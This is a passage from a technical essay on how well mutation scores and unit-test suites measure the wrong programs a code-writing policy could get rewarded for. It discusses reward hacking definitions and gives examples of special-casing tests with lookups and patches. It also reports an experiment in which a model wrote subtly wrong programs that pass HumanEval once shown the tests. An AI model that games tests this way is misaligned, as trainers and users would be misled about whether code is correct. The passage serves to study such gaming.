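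Of these 571 tests, 277 ran no new lines, so a tester who kept only tests that increased line coverage would have discarded them. Engineers reviewed 191 of the generated tests and accepted 73%.

Models also write many mutants that don't change the program's behavior. Foster and colleagues checked a sample of 381 by hand and found that 36% were equivalent in this way. Often the model had only added a comment marking a bug, without changing the code. When asked in a separate step to identify equivalent mutants, the same model found only 47% of them. Combining that step with removing comments and discarding the mutants that were then identical to the original raised this to 96%, and 95% of the mutants flagged were equivalent. The researchers think this worked mainly because most of the cases were obvious.

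Meta now also uses mutants to look for bugs in new code. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in production since September 2025. When a developer submits a risky change, a model infers what the change is for and lists ways it could go wrong. The system turns each risk into a mutant of the old code, writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the mutant, and runs those tests on the developer's change. Using this and a simpler workflow, the team contacted engineers about 41 suspicious changes. The engineers confirmed 8 real bugs, 4 of which would have caused serious failures.

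### Mutants aimed at the tests

Models usually write mutants without targeting gaps in the tests. Kiele and colleagues measured the effect of showing the model the tests and asking for a wrong program that passes them. They used HumanEval, whose problems have about eight tests each, and checked the surviving mutants against EvalPlus, an extended suite with about 80 times as many tests.

They first ran mutmut's fixed operators as a baseline, which produced 1,778 mutants, excluding those that did not run or timed out. HumanEval's own tests killed 1,473 of these. EvalPlus killed another 126, which HumanEval's tests had wrongly accepted. The remaining 179 passed both suites and may be equivalent to the original code. The mutation score of HumanEval's tests is therefore between 83%, if none of the 179 are equivalent, and 92%, if all are.

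They then gave Gemini 3.1 Pro each problem and its reference solution and asked for one subtly wrong version. Without the tests in the prompt, the model succeeded on 12.2% of the problems, meaning its program passed HumanEval's tests but failed EvalPlus. With the tests in the prompt, it succeeded on 87.8% (144 of 164). The model had one attempt per problem and could not run its code.

The second figure is slightly too low because EvalPlus also misses some bugs. One of the researchers examined the nine HumanEval mutants that passed both suites in this setting and judged two to be equivalent and seven to be real bugs. Counting those seven, the model wrote a wrong program that passed the tests for 151 of the 164 problems (92%), although those tests had rejected at least 83% of the rule-based mutants.

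## What it means to measure the space of accepted wrong programs

HumanEval's tests did well against rule-based mutants and badly against Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results are consistent because they describe different collections of wrong programs. Defining exactly what each result measures requires three sets.

Let C be the set of correct programs for a task, and A(T) the set of programs that pass every test in a suite T. The wrongly accepted set is

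W(T) = A(T) − C,

the programs that pass but are not correct. (These letters have nothing to do with the conditions A, B and C of the leap-year rule.) A false rejection is a program in C but not in A(T). For the four leap-year tests, W(T) contains the lookup `y in (1996, 2000)`, the patched rule `y % 4 == 0 and y != 1900` and the mutant with 200 in place of 400. A new test can remove programs from A(T) but can't let any in, so W(T) never grows as the suite does.

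Only a program's answers decide which of these sets it belongs to. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, discuss a faulty leap-year condition from a journal article, which in Python would read

```python
y % 4 == 0 or (y % 100 == 0 and y % 400 == 0)
```

Every year divisible by 400 is also divisible by 4, so the condition gives the same answers as `y % 4 == 0`. Both fail the suite's test for 1900.

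### Why counting doesn't work

The obvious way to measure W(T) is to count its members. Counting functions, meaning distinct lists of answers, gives a finite number. Program texts can't be counted this way, because adding comments turns one wrong program into infinitely many. Over the 400 years from 1601 to 2000, a function answers True or False for each year, so there are 2^400 functions, and exactly one is right. Each of the four tests fixes one answer, so together they accept 2^396 functions, a number with 120 digits, and all but one of them are wrong.

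That number doesn't depend on which years the suite tests, because any four tests on different years accept exactly 2^396 functions. A suite that tests 1993, 1994, 1995 and 1997, all ordinary years, gets the same count as the original suite, even though it accepts a function that always returns False. The share of wrong functions accepted has the same problem. It is about one in 16 for any four tests, one in 1,000 for any ten and one in a million for any twenty, even if all twenty are on ordinary years.

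Almost all of the 2^400 functions are ones that nobody would write. A function picked at random is right on about 200 of the 400 years, while the faulty condition from the journal, which a person did write, is wrong on three. A useful measure therefore has to weight wrong programs by how likely someone is to write them.

### The wrong-accept rate under a distribution

Let q be a probability distribution over programs. It could describe a policy, a group of programmers, a mutation tool or an attacker. Write q(S) for the probability that a program drawn from q belongs to the set S. The wrong-accept rate of T under q is the chance that a wrong program from q passes:

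r(T, q) = q(W(T)) / (1 − q(C)).

The wrong-accept rate, the share of wrong programs that a suite accepts, differs from the share of passing programs that are wrong, which a trainer would find by reading the code that earned the reward. Suppose a suite accepts every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If a policy is right on 100 of 1,000 attempts, 45 of its 900 wrong programs also pass, so 31% of the rewarded programs are wrong. If the policy is right on 900 attempts, only 5 wrong programs pass, and the share falls to 0.6%.

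The two quantities can differ widely in practice. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write both a repair and a test for it. On 270 SWE-bench Verified tasks held out of training, the model's tests accepted 12.6% of wrong repairs, but only 41.7% of the repairs they accepted were correct, as judged by the benchmark's own tests.

If q gives equal probability to every non-equivalent mutant, this rate equals one minus the mutation score, because q(C) is 0 and q(W(T)) is the share of those mutants that survive. The choice of mutation operators therefore determines q.

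The operators were not chosen to match what programmers or models write. The 17 leap-year mutants amount to only 13 different functions over the years 1601 to 2000. Deleting the 400-year exception, changing 400 to 399 and changing 400 to 401 all produce a function that is wrong only on 2000, so that mistake gets 3/17 of the weight. The functions that always return True and always return False get 2/17 each, and the lookup gets none.

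The subsuming mutation score is also one minus a wrong-accept rate, with the weight spread over fewer mutants.

### From mutants to a policy

Zhu and colleagues wrote in 1997 that the exact relationship between an adequacy criterion and the correctness of software that meets it remained unclear. A short argument shows what would have to be true for mutation score to be informative about a policy.

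For each wrong function f, let m(f) be the share of mutants that behave like f, and let w(f) be the share of the policy's wrong programs that do. Suppose that some number k satisfies w(f) ≤ k × m(f) for every wrong f. In words, the policy never favours a mistake more than k times as strongly as the mutants do. Adding up both sides over the functions in W(T) gives

policy's wrong-accept rate = Σ w(f) ≤ k × Σ m(f) = k(1 − mutation score).

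If the tester adds the 200 mutant to the other 17, the score is 17/18. With k = 3, the policy's wrong-accept rate is at most 3/18, or 17%. The number k can't be below 1, because the shares on each side add up to 1. Once k reaches 18, the bound in this example is 100%, which any rate satisfies.

The bound fails if the policy ever writes a lookup such as `y in (1996, 2000)`, because no mutant behaves like that function and so its m(f) is 0. Even if the policy writes it only once in a million attempts, no finite k satisfies the condition. A perfect mutation score would prove that the policy's wrong-accept rate was zero if k were finite, but without a finite k it puts no limit on that rate.

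A weaker version survives. Let ε be the share of the policy's wrong programs that behave like none of the mutants, and let k apply only to the rest. Then

policy's wrong-accept rate ≤ ε + k(1 − mutation score).

Suppose that 90% of a policy's wrong leap-year programs are the plain rule, 8% forget the 400-year exception and 2% are the patched rule with `y != 1900`. The suite kills every mutant, so the bound is 2% whatever k is, and the actual rate is also 2%. But ε has to be measured on the policy's programs and can't be derived from the mutation score. It also goes out of date during training, because training rewards exactly the programs in that 2%.

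Nobody knows k for a real policy in advance, but experiments can put a lower bound on it. Mohsin and colleagues ran their model's tests on wrong repairs from four sources, each further from the mutants used in training. The tests rejected 91% of mutants from the operators used in training, 84% of mutants from other operators, 79% of variants from a different generator and 74% of mistaken repairs written by independent systems. The wrong-accept rate rose from 9% to 26%, so k is at least 2.9 between the first source and the last.

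Some of that gap may come from training, since the model had practised on the familiar operators. The HumanEval result involves no such practice and gives a larger figure. The tests accepted at most 17% of mutmut's non-equivalent mutants but 92% of the attempts by Gemini, which was trying to get past the tests, so k is at least 5 there.

Some researchers claim only that mutants rank test suites correctly, even if the percentages don't carry over. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022), a study of tools that look for bugs by running programs on many generated inputs, calls the number of surviving mutants a "true ordinal measure" of the defects left in a program. This claim rests on the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests which catch small errors also catch larger ones.

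The leap-year function shows how a ranking by mutation score can reverse. Tests on 2004 and 1999 kill only 9 of the 17 mutants, but they reject `y in (1996, 2000)`, which the perfect-scoring suite accepts. For a policy that often writes that lookup, the low-scoring suite would be better. The advantage wouldn't last if the policy trained against the low-scoring suite, because `y == 2004` passes both of its tests.

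### When the mutants are only a sample

The five operators give exactly 17 leap-year mutants, so a tester can run all of them and the score has no sampling error. Running every mutant is often impossible, because a large codebase has too many and a language model can keep writing new ones indefinitely. In those cases, the tester runs M mutants and estimates the rate for the rest.

Suppose all M fail the tests. If the true wrong-accept rate for mutants were ρ, the chance of seeing no survivors in M independent draws would be (1 − ρ)^M. Mohsin and colleagues give the resulting one-sided 95% upper bound, the value of ρ at which that chance falls to 5%:

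ρ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/M).

The table shows the bound for several values of M, and what it becomes for a policy with k = 3.

| Mutants drawn, all killed | Upper bound for mutants | Upper bound for a policy with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 16.2% | 48.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

If the 17 mutants had been random draws from a larger supply, a perfect score would still have been compatible with a rate of about 16%. The upper bound on that rate is roughly 3/M, where M is the number of mutants.

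Mohsin and colleagues state this bound for fixed tests and mutants drawn independently from a fixed distribution. In practice the tests usually aren't fixed, because a tester who finds a surviving mutant writes a test to kill it and repeats this until none are left. Zero survivors is then a result of the procedure, not evidence about other mutants. To use the bound, the tester has to draw a fresh sample after the last change to the suite. The bound is also invalid if the tester wrongly dismisses survivors as equivalent.

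More draws don't help with programs outside the supply. A thousand killed mutants lower the first column's bound to 0.3% but leave ε unchanged. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* gives the same warning about its own measurements. Its stricter checkers had a false-positive rate of zero on the wrong answers that the experiment generated, but that rate doesn't cover all possible wrong answers. Bounds from running a program on random inputs avoid this problem because they hold no matter who wrote the program.

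### Hackable or not

Reinforcement learning researchers have a formal definition of a reward that optimization can exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, with a proxy, which the training uses. Let J(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

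J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, changing from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is not hackable, at least for a robot that always cleans the same rooms, because it never ranks one set of clean rooms above another that the owner prefers.

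For a unit-test reward, J_proxy(π) is the probability that the policy writes a program in A(T), and J_true(π) is the probability that it writes one in C. A policy that writes the correct leap-year rule half the time and the always-False function otherwise scores 0.5 on both. Another policy writes the correct rule 40% of the time, the lookup 30% and always-False 30%. Its test reward is higher, at 0.7, but its true reward is lower, at 0.4, so the rewards are hackable.

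The same trick works for any suite that accepts one wrong program and rejects at least one program. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes all stochastic policies, a proxy can be unhackable only if it is constant or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The result still holds if the set is restricted to policies with a nearly perfect proxy score or to nearly deterministic policies.

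For the leap-year function over 400 years, this gives an odd classification. A suite that tests all 400 years is unhackable, but one that tests 399 is hackable because it accepts a function that is wrong only on the missing year. A suite of one test is also hackable. An empty suite is unhackable again, since it rewards every program equally and no change of policy can raise the reward. The definition is binary, and it classifies almost every test suite that anyone would use as hackable.

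If policies instead always write the same program for a given task, the reward on a single task is unhackable as long as correct programs pass, because no change can raise the reward above what a correct program earns. Two tasks are enough to make it hackable. Replacing a policy that solves the leap-year task and fails a sorting task with one that special-cases the tests for both raises the number of suites passed from one to two but lowers the number of correct programs from one to zero.

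Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that are not all alike, some imperfect but unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's condition, which must exclude sets of policies whose behaviour varies along only one line. Neither version implies that a given test suite is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a related objection, that hackability can't be used to predict whether the trained policy will do well or badly.

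### Attempts at a graded version

Skalse and colleagues suggest two ways to relax the definition. One ignores pairs of policies whose true rewards differ by less than some threshold. The other measures how many policies the proxy puts in the wrong order, which requires an assumption about how likely training is to encounter each policy. Measuring the space of accepted wrong programs likewise requires a probability distribution over programs.

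*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses the signed proxy gap, g(π) = J_proxy(π) − J_true(π). For a test reward that accepts every correct program, the gap is the probability that the policy writes a program in W(T). In the example above it is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, the share of lookups. If the tests also reject some correct programs, the gap is lower than this probability. For example, if 10% of a policy's programs are wrong but accepted and another 10% are correct but rejected, the gap is zero. The paper recommends reporting both rewards alongside the gap, and suggests comparing the gap with that of the starting policy to separate the initial error from what optimization adds.

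The same paper distinguishes the largest gap among all policies in a class from the gap that training reaches. For test rewards, the largest gap over all policies is another yes-or-no measure, because it is 1 whenever W(T) contains anything, since some policy writes the lookup every time. The gap that training reaches can take any value between 0 and 1, but it depends on the search procedure and its budget as well as on the tests.

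In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues start from a reference policy instead. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on that policy, and call it hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. It is hard to apply to a test reward, because a policy that always writes the correct rule and one that always writes the lookup both maximize the reward, so whether the reward counts as hackable depends on which policy training produces.

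The correlation itself is a graded quantity. If writing a whole program counts as one action and all correct programs pass, the squared correlation between passing and being correct equals

(share of passing programs that are correct) × (share of wrong programs that fail).

In the earlier example with a wrong-accept rate of 5%, the correlation is 0.81 for the policy that is right 10% of the time and 0.97 for the one that is right 90% of the time. The suite is the same in both cases, so the correlation depends on the policy as well as the suite.

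*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies families of distributions in which one parameter sets how strongly the proxy is optimized. Under fairly general conditions, as optimization increases, the true reward either only rises, only falls, or changes direction once. The paper uses "hacking threshold" for the point past which more optimization lowers the true reward.

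### Limiting the alternatives

Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s asked instead whether tests could rule out every wrong program in a restricted set. Budd and colleagues took this approach to mutation testing, and said its conclusion applies only if the program under test is correct or "close" to a correct one. They also conceded that any system for testing real programs will accept some wrong ones, so they asked which kinds of error could go undetected.

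To find out, they gave an expert 11 Fortran programs containing 25 known errors. For each error, the expert tried to build tests that the faulty program passed but that killed all of its mutants. The expert succeeded for 5 errors and could not do it for the other 20. The researchers judged that branch testing would have caught only 8 of the 25. The mutants were made from the faulty program, whereas a trainer who checks a reward in advance mutates the reference solution.

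Building on a distinction that Budd and Angluin drew in 1982, Bergadano and Gunetti (1996), in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, define adequacy relative to an explicit, restricted set of alternative programs. A suite is adequate for a program if it distinguishes the program from every alternative in the set that behaves differently, so W(T), in the notation above, contains none of the alternatives. The alternatives need not be mutants, and Bergadano and Gunetti argue that no general-purpose set would be useful, because different problems lead to different mistakes.

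Their method builds such a suite step by step. It finds an alternative that agrees with the reference on all tests so far, adds an input on which the two differ, and repeats until no wrong alternative is left. Take the four wrong programs from the first leap-year table as the alternatives:

1. With no tests, the always-False function is a candidate, and a test on 1996 removes it.
2. The plain rule `y % 4 == 0` passes that test, and a test on 1900 removes it.
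3. The lookup `y in (1996, 2000)` passes both, and a test on 2004 removes it.
4. The patched rule with `y != 1900` passes all three, and a test on 1800 removes it.

The resulting suite has four tests, as many as the original, and rejects all four wrong programs. It accepts a lookup, `y in (1996, 2004)`, that was not among the alternatives.

This procedure is also a learning procedure in which each test, with its expected answer, is an example. The suite is adequate exactly when a learner who knows the set of alternatives could identify the reference from those examples alone. Weyuker proposed a similar idea in 1983, judging a suite by whether someone could infer the program from its inputs and outputs.

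*Software Testing as A Problem of Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) summarizes theorems from a 1996 paper that generalize the link between testing and learning. If the program and its specification both belong to a set of functions that a learner can identify from examples, a finite number of tests can settle whether the program is correct. A probabilistic version scores a test suite between 0 and 1, and the score is related to how reliably a program that passes random tests will behave. It measures a program's behaviour over inputs, not the share of wrong programs that pass.

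Both results hold only if the specification lies in a set small enough to learn, and only for programs that the assumptions cover. A language model can write a lookup table for any suite that leaves an input untested. If the alternatives include everything the model could write, a suite must test every input to be adequate.

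## The competent programmer hypothesis and the coupling effect

Mutation testing avoids the need to test every input by assuming that people write some wrong programs far more often than others. According to *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (Stein, Herbold and colleagues, 2021), it rests on two main assumptions. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, goes back to a 1978 remark by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward that programmers "create programs that are close to being correct!" The second, the coupling effect, is their claim that tests that uncover simple errors are often "also effective in uncovering much more complex errors".

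For a unit-test reward, the argument from a high mutation score to few wrong accepts needs one more assumption:

1. The wrong programs that the policy writes are close to the reference solution and differ from it by a few simple mistakes (the competent programmer hypothesis).
2. Tests that catch simple mistakes one at a time also catch most programs that combine several of them (the coupling effect).
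3. The author of a wrong program did not choose its mistakes with the tests, or the results of the tests, in view.

A human programmer trying to write correct code normally satisfies the last condition, so nobody needed to state it explicitly, but a policy rewarded for every pass may not satisfy it.

The assumptions correspond to parts of the bound ε + k(1 − mutation score) on the policy's wrong-accept rate. The term ε is the share of the policy's wrong programs that behave like no mutant, and k limits how much more often the policy makes a mistake than the mutation operators do. If wrong programs are close to the reference, as the competent programmer hypothesis assumes, ε should be small. If the coupling effect holds, the tests also reject most of the programs counted in ε that combine several mutants. If the policy ignores the tests when it writes a program, it should not systematically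 favour the mistakes they miss.

In their version of the argument, Budd and colleagues concluded only that a program that passes the tests is either correct or "pathological". A program written by a competent programmer who understands the task well is not pathological. The lookup `y in (1996, 2000)` is pathological in this sense.

### How killing a mutant can expose another error

A plausible explanation for the coupling effect is that killing a mutant often requires an unusual input, and unusual inputs also expose unrelated errors.

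Budd and colleagues give an example from an IBM statistics routine that sorts observations into intervals. Other researchers had planted an error that made the routine read the upper limit of the data where it should have read the number of intervals. One mutant, in a different line, replaces a variable with the constant 1, and a tester can kill it only by choosing an upper limit below 1. The faulty line then sets the number of intervals to zero or less, and the routine tries to use an array element that doesn't exist. Killing the mutant therefore reveals the planted error, even though the mutant does not resemble it.

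### Errors that mask each other

The coupling effect does not hold when two errors mask each other, so that each alone makes a test fail but a program with both passes.

Suppose the leap-year suite tests 2001 instead of 1999. Both are ordinary years, so the suite (1996, 2001, 1900 and 2000) still has full MC/DC, and it still kills all 17 mutants. Now combine the mutant that flips `y % 4 == 0` to `y % 4 != 0` with the mutant that changes 4 to 3:

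```python
def is_leap(y):
    return y % 3 != 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
```

Either change alone gives the wrong answer on 1996, 2001 and 2000. Together they cancel out on all three years, so the program passes the suite even though it is wrong on 232 of the 400 years from 1601 to 2000. The program fails the original suite, but only because 1999 is not divisible by 3.

The function here has only two possible answers, so a second error can easily mask the first by turning a wrong answer back into the right one. Wah's theory of the coupling effect, from the 1990s, explains why masking should be rarer in functions with more possible answers. Wah treated a program as a chain of functions, each mapping the same finite set of n values one-to-one onto itself, and assumed that every such function was equally likely. If an early step produces a wrong value and a later step is also faulty,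 the later step has about a 1/n chance of restoring the right answer. That chance is about one in four billion for a 32-bit integer and at least one in two for a true-or-false answer.

*The Theory of Composite Faults* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2017) reports that critics found this model too simple. Real programs often have far more possible inputs than outputs, and the leap-year function is an extreme case. The paper extends the theory to more general functions and restates the claim as a probability: tests that detect a fault on its own will very probably still detect it when other faults are present. The claim excludes pairs of faults that interact so strongly that together they behave like a new fault.

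Budd and colleagues had found a related limit in decision tables, which list the actions to take for each combination of conditions. They proved that tests which kill every mutant with one changed entry also rule out every other table with the same conditions and actions, as long as no two rules lead to the same set of actions. The result can fail without that restriction. They constructed two tables with four conditions each that agree on eight inputs, enough to kill all the mutants of one table, but differ on a ninth. A yes-or-no function with more than two cases always breaks the restriction, because some cases must share an answer. The coupling effect is therefore likely to be weaker on tasks with yes-or-no answers than on tasks that return a number or a list.

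Okun, Black and Yesha (2004) show in *Fault Classes and Fault Coupling in Boolean Specifications* that, even in logical expressions, masking does not occur for several important classes of fault if the expression uses only certain operators.

In experiments, masking has been rare. DeMillo and colleagues generated more than 22,000 combined mutants, and the tests that had killed the simple mutants killed these too. The results of a larger study by Offutt in 1992 supported the coupling effect for the faults it covered. In that study, tests that killed all the single-change mutants also killed more than 99% of those with two or three changes.

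Other researchers look for the exceptions because they are useful. If every test that kills a combined mutant also kills both of its parts, the combined mutant can replace those two and save computation. *Do Mutations of Strongly Subsuming Second-Order Mutants Really Mask Each Other?*, by Diniz, Ferreira and colleagues, examines whether the two changes in such mutants hide each other.

### Real bugs and the mutants coupled to them

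Combining mutants shows only how mutants interact with each other. In 2014, Just and colleagues tested the coupling effect on real bugs. They mutated the corrected version of each program and counted a bug as coupled if some mutant failed only on tests that reveal the bug. They found such mutants for 73% of 357 bugs in Java programs.

For example, suppose the leap-year function is missing its 400-year exception, a bug that only the test on 2000 reveals. Three of the 17 mutants fail on 2000 and on no other test, so the bug is coupled.

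In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea at Google. Most of the study covers how developers responded to almost 15 million mutants over six years, but the evidence on coupling comes from 1,502 high-priority bugs and almost 400,000 mutants. The researchers mutated both the buggy code and the fixed code. A mutant counted as coupled if the tests that existed before the fix didn't kill it but the tests that came with the fix did.

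A coupled mutant existed for 1,043 of the bugs, or 70%. The existing tests already ran the code where the bugs arose, so measuring coverage would not have revealed a gap there. The bugs were not trivial, since half of the fixes changed more than 46 lines.

The researchers examined 50 of the 459 uncoupled bugs by hand. For 27 of them, a stronger or additional operator could have produced a coupled mutant. For the other 23, they could not think of a suitable operator, for example because the bug was in a configuration or a higher-level specification. If the sample is representative, no mutation operator would produce a coupled mutant for about one in seven of all the bugs in the study. Petrović and colleagues conclude that mutation testing can show whether code implements an algorithm correctly but not whether it is the right algorithm.

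Even a coupled bug can escape a suite that kills every mutant. Suppose the leap-year suite has only 1996, 1999 and 2000, and the bug is the patched rule `y % 4 == 0 and y != 1900`. A test on 1800 reveals the bug and also kills the surviving mutant `y % 4 == 0`, so the bug is coupled to that mutant. But a tester who sees the mutant survive could just as well add 1900, which kills the mutant but doesn't reveal the bug. Coupling means that the surviving mutant points to the right part of the code, but it doesn't guarantee that the tester will write the test that catches the bug.

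Coupled mutants are also a small minority. In data on 1,692 real faults, Titcheu Chekam and colleagues found that only 2% of the killable mutants were fault revealing, so that tests written to kill them would also expose the fault. Removing redundant mutants raised the share to 17%. A suite can therefore kill 98% of the killable mutants without killing the few that are coupled to a particular bug.

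### How close human bugs are to mutants

The evidence for the competent programmer hypothesis is weaker. Stein and colleagues review two early studies that each classified the faults in a single project by hand. One judged about 20% of the faults to be simple, and the other about 85%. A later study of more than 4,000 open-source projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell found that most bug fixes changed far more code than a typical mutation operator does. Stein and colleagues object that about 40% of the reports labelled as bugs in issue trackers are not bugs, and that developers often mix unrelated changes into a fix.

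In a more direct test, they took 397 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with their fixes, and searched for a chain of mutations that would turn each fix back into the buggy code. The 11 default operators of the mutation tool PIT recreated only 14 bugs exactly, each with a single mutation. Adding five broader operators, such as one that swaps any name for another valid name, raised the total to 27, with chains of up to four mutations.

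Mutations could partly recreate many more bugs, usually reproducing 50% to 70% of the necessary changes. The researchers doubled the length of these partial chains of mutations to estimate how many a full recreation would take. By that estimate, 40% of the bugs need at most 4 mutations, 60% at most 10, and 80% at most 20.

Stein and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis, since most bugs need only a modest number of changes. They acknowledge that they would reach the opposite conclusion under a stricter reading that allows only one mutation per bug. The estimate also leaves out the bugs they could not recreate even in part. A program 20 mutations away from a correct one is close only in a loose sense, and a mutation tool that makes one change at a time will never produce it.

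The operators failed mainly because many bugs involve an extra method call or conditional block. A general-purpose operator would have to choose a suitable call or condition from practically infinite options and put it in the right place. Stein and colleagues therefore doubt that the competent programmer hypothesis explains why mutation testing works. They suggest that the coupling effect alone may be enough to explain it, or that even unrealistic mutants expose tests that check too little.

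### Mutants written by language models

Language models can write mutants that are closer to real bugs than those from rule-based tools. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared several tools on 851 real Java bugs, 605 from Defects4J and 246 from programming contests. Each tool mutated the fixed code, and a bug counted as detected if a test that reveals it also killed at least one mutant. DeepSeek-V3, given six real bugs from another collection as examples, detected 91.1% of the bugs. Two rule-based tools, Major and PIT, detected 66.9% and 40.1%.

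This is an easy standard to meet. If the leap-year bug is the missing 400-year exception, 8 of the 17 mutants fail on 2000 and would count, including the function that always returns False. Wang and colleagues also used a stricter measure, the Ochiai coefficient, which compares the set of tests that fail on the mutant, F_m, with the set that fail on the bug, F_b:

Ochiai = |F_m ∩ F_b| / √(|F_m| × |F_b|).

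The always-False function fails on 1996 and 2000 and the bug fails only on 2000, so the coefficient is 1/√2, or 0.71. A mutant that fails exactly the same tests as the bug gets 1. On average, DeepSeek-V3's mutants scored 0.60, Major's 0.36 and PIT's 0.23, so DeepSeek-V3 also leads on this stricter measure.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. The Defects4J bugs are old enough that the models may have seen them in training. The contest problems were chosen from March to June 2024 to avoid this, but DeepSeek-V3 came out later. GPT-4o, whose training data ended in 2023, detected 89.9% of all the bugs, so leaked contest problems probably explain little of the result. The number of mutants also matters, because a tool that makes more has more chances to detect a bug. *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* (2023), which compares mutants made by program-repair tools with those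 of PIT and Major, samples the larger sets down to the size of Major's. In Wang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3 produced about 33,600 mutants and Major about 20,800. PIT produced about 341,000 and still did worst, so quantity can't be the main explanation.

The projects' tests scored higher on the realistic mutants, killing 75% of DeepSeek-V3's but only 52% of Major's. A trainer who switched from Major to DeepSeek-V3 would have seen the same tests score higher, and might have mistaken this for evidence of a safer reward.

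### Whether models' honest mistakes resemble human ones

Wang and colleagues asked models to write bugs on purpose, so their results don't show what mistakes models make when asked for correct code. Those mistakes may still resemble human ones, because models learn to program largely from code that people wrote and can evidently imitate human bugs well. For example, a model that has only partly learned the leap-year rule will probably write `y % 4 == 0`, as a person would.

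But even if the policy's mistakes resembled human mistakes, they would not necessarily resemble mutants. Standard mutation operators could not produce most of the human bugs that Stein and colleagues studied, and models also make mistakes of omission, such as Rajan's example of an incomplete lexer registry. Mohsin and colleagues' results also suggest a difference, since their model's tests rejected a smaller share of independent systems' mistaken repairs than of mutants.

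The competent programmer hypothesis, as Budd and colleagues state it, also requires an author who understands the task. Trainers deliberately include problems that the policy often fails, and its programs for those problems may be far from correct. But a program that is badly wrong by accident usually fails several tests, which makes this problem less serious. The always-False function, for instance, fails two of the four leap-year tests.

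For honest mistakes, mutation score probably helps identify weak suites, especially if a language model writes the mutants, but it underestimates the wrong-accept rate. A trainer could measure the size of the underestimate by collecting wrong programs from the policy before any reward training and running the suite on them.

### Why special-casing escapes both hypotheses

The lookup `y in (1996, 2000)` contains none of the reference's remainder operations, so it is not a slightly faulty version of the leap-year rule. Nobody who understood the rule and tried to implement it would write a list of two years.

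The coupling effect also gives no reason to expect the suite to catch the lookup, because the suite misses all of its component errors. The lookup can be broken down into 95 small errors, each of which gets a single leap year wrong, such as 1992, and the suite tests none of those years.

The patched rule `y % 4 == 0 and y != 1900` looks more like a competent programmer's mistake, because it is almost correct. It makes two changes to the reference. The first deletes the century clause, which leaves the plain rule, and the test on 1900 catches that. The second adds `y != 1900`, which masks the first error on that test. Wah's calculation and Offutt's experiments suggest that masking is rare when errors arise independently of the tests. Here the author added the second change to make the failing test pass, so the masking was certain.

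Added conditions like this one are also among the changes that Stein and colleagues found hardest to produce with mutation operators. Both the lookup and the patch therefore count towards ε.

### Adding special-casing to the mutation operators

A tester could respond by writing mutation operators that add special cases for particular inputs. The meaning of the resulting score would depend on which inputs those special cases may cover.

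If the operator builds its lookup from the suite under test, the mutant passes every test by construction. Any suite that leaves some input untested would then have one guaranteed survivor, so the operator would lower the scores of good and bad suites without distinguishing between them.

An operator that builds the lookup from a fixed list, such as the examples printed in the task description, is more informative. Suppose those examples are that 1996 is a leap year and 1900 is not. The mutant `y == 1996` passes both, and the suite kills it only because the suite also tests 2000. This mutant shows whether the tests go beyond what the policy can read in the task. If a training set-up ran only the printed examples, the mutant would survive and reveal the weakness.

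A third kind of operator replaces part of the rule with a list of up to m values. The patched rule is such a mutant with m = 1, because it replaces the century clause with the year 1900. The reference sorts years into four groups, and the suite has one test in each. If a mutant gets one group wrong except for m listed years, a suite with m + 1 tests in that group always kills it. The four-test suite can therefore miss even a mutant that lists one year. With ten tests per group, it would kill every mutant that lists up to nine.

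This last score measures how many values an author would have to write down to pass without learning the rule. It also increases with additional tests of the same kind, which MC/DC and ordinary mutation score don't count. But it is not a wrong-accept rate, because it doesn't include how likely the policy is to write a list of ten years. One of the code changes that Rajan found in training data stored a whole table of answers, so requiring a long list doesn't reliably prevent this.

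Wrong programs could still pass the tests if lists were ruled out. Kiele and colleagues told their models to plan a minimal change to the reference solution and forbade arbitrary "magic numbers", which excludes most lookups and patches such as `y != 1900`. Their prompt asked for the kind of mistake that the competent programmer hypothesis describes. Gemini 3.1 Pro still got a wrong program past HumanEval's tests on most of the problems when it could read the tests, and on few when it couldn't. The instructions were otherwise almost identical, so most of the difference came from seeing the tests before choosing a mistake.

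## Whether the scores predict the detection of real bugs

Most real bugs have some mutant coupled to them, but that doesn't mean suites with higher scores catch more bugs. Researchers have checked whether they do by correlating scores with bug detection across thousands of suites.

Many of these studies use Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs and their fixes. A suite detects a bug if at least one of its tests passes on the fixed code and fails on the buggy code. For a unit-test reward, the fixed code corresponds to the reference solution and the buggy code to a wrong program. The wrong program would get the reward if the suite missed its bug, so the share of bugs a suite misses is its wrong-accept rate for human mistakes.

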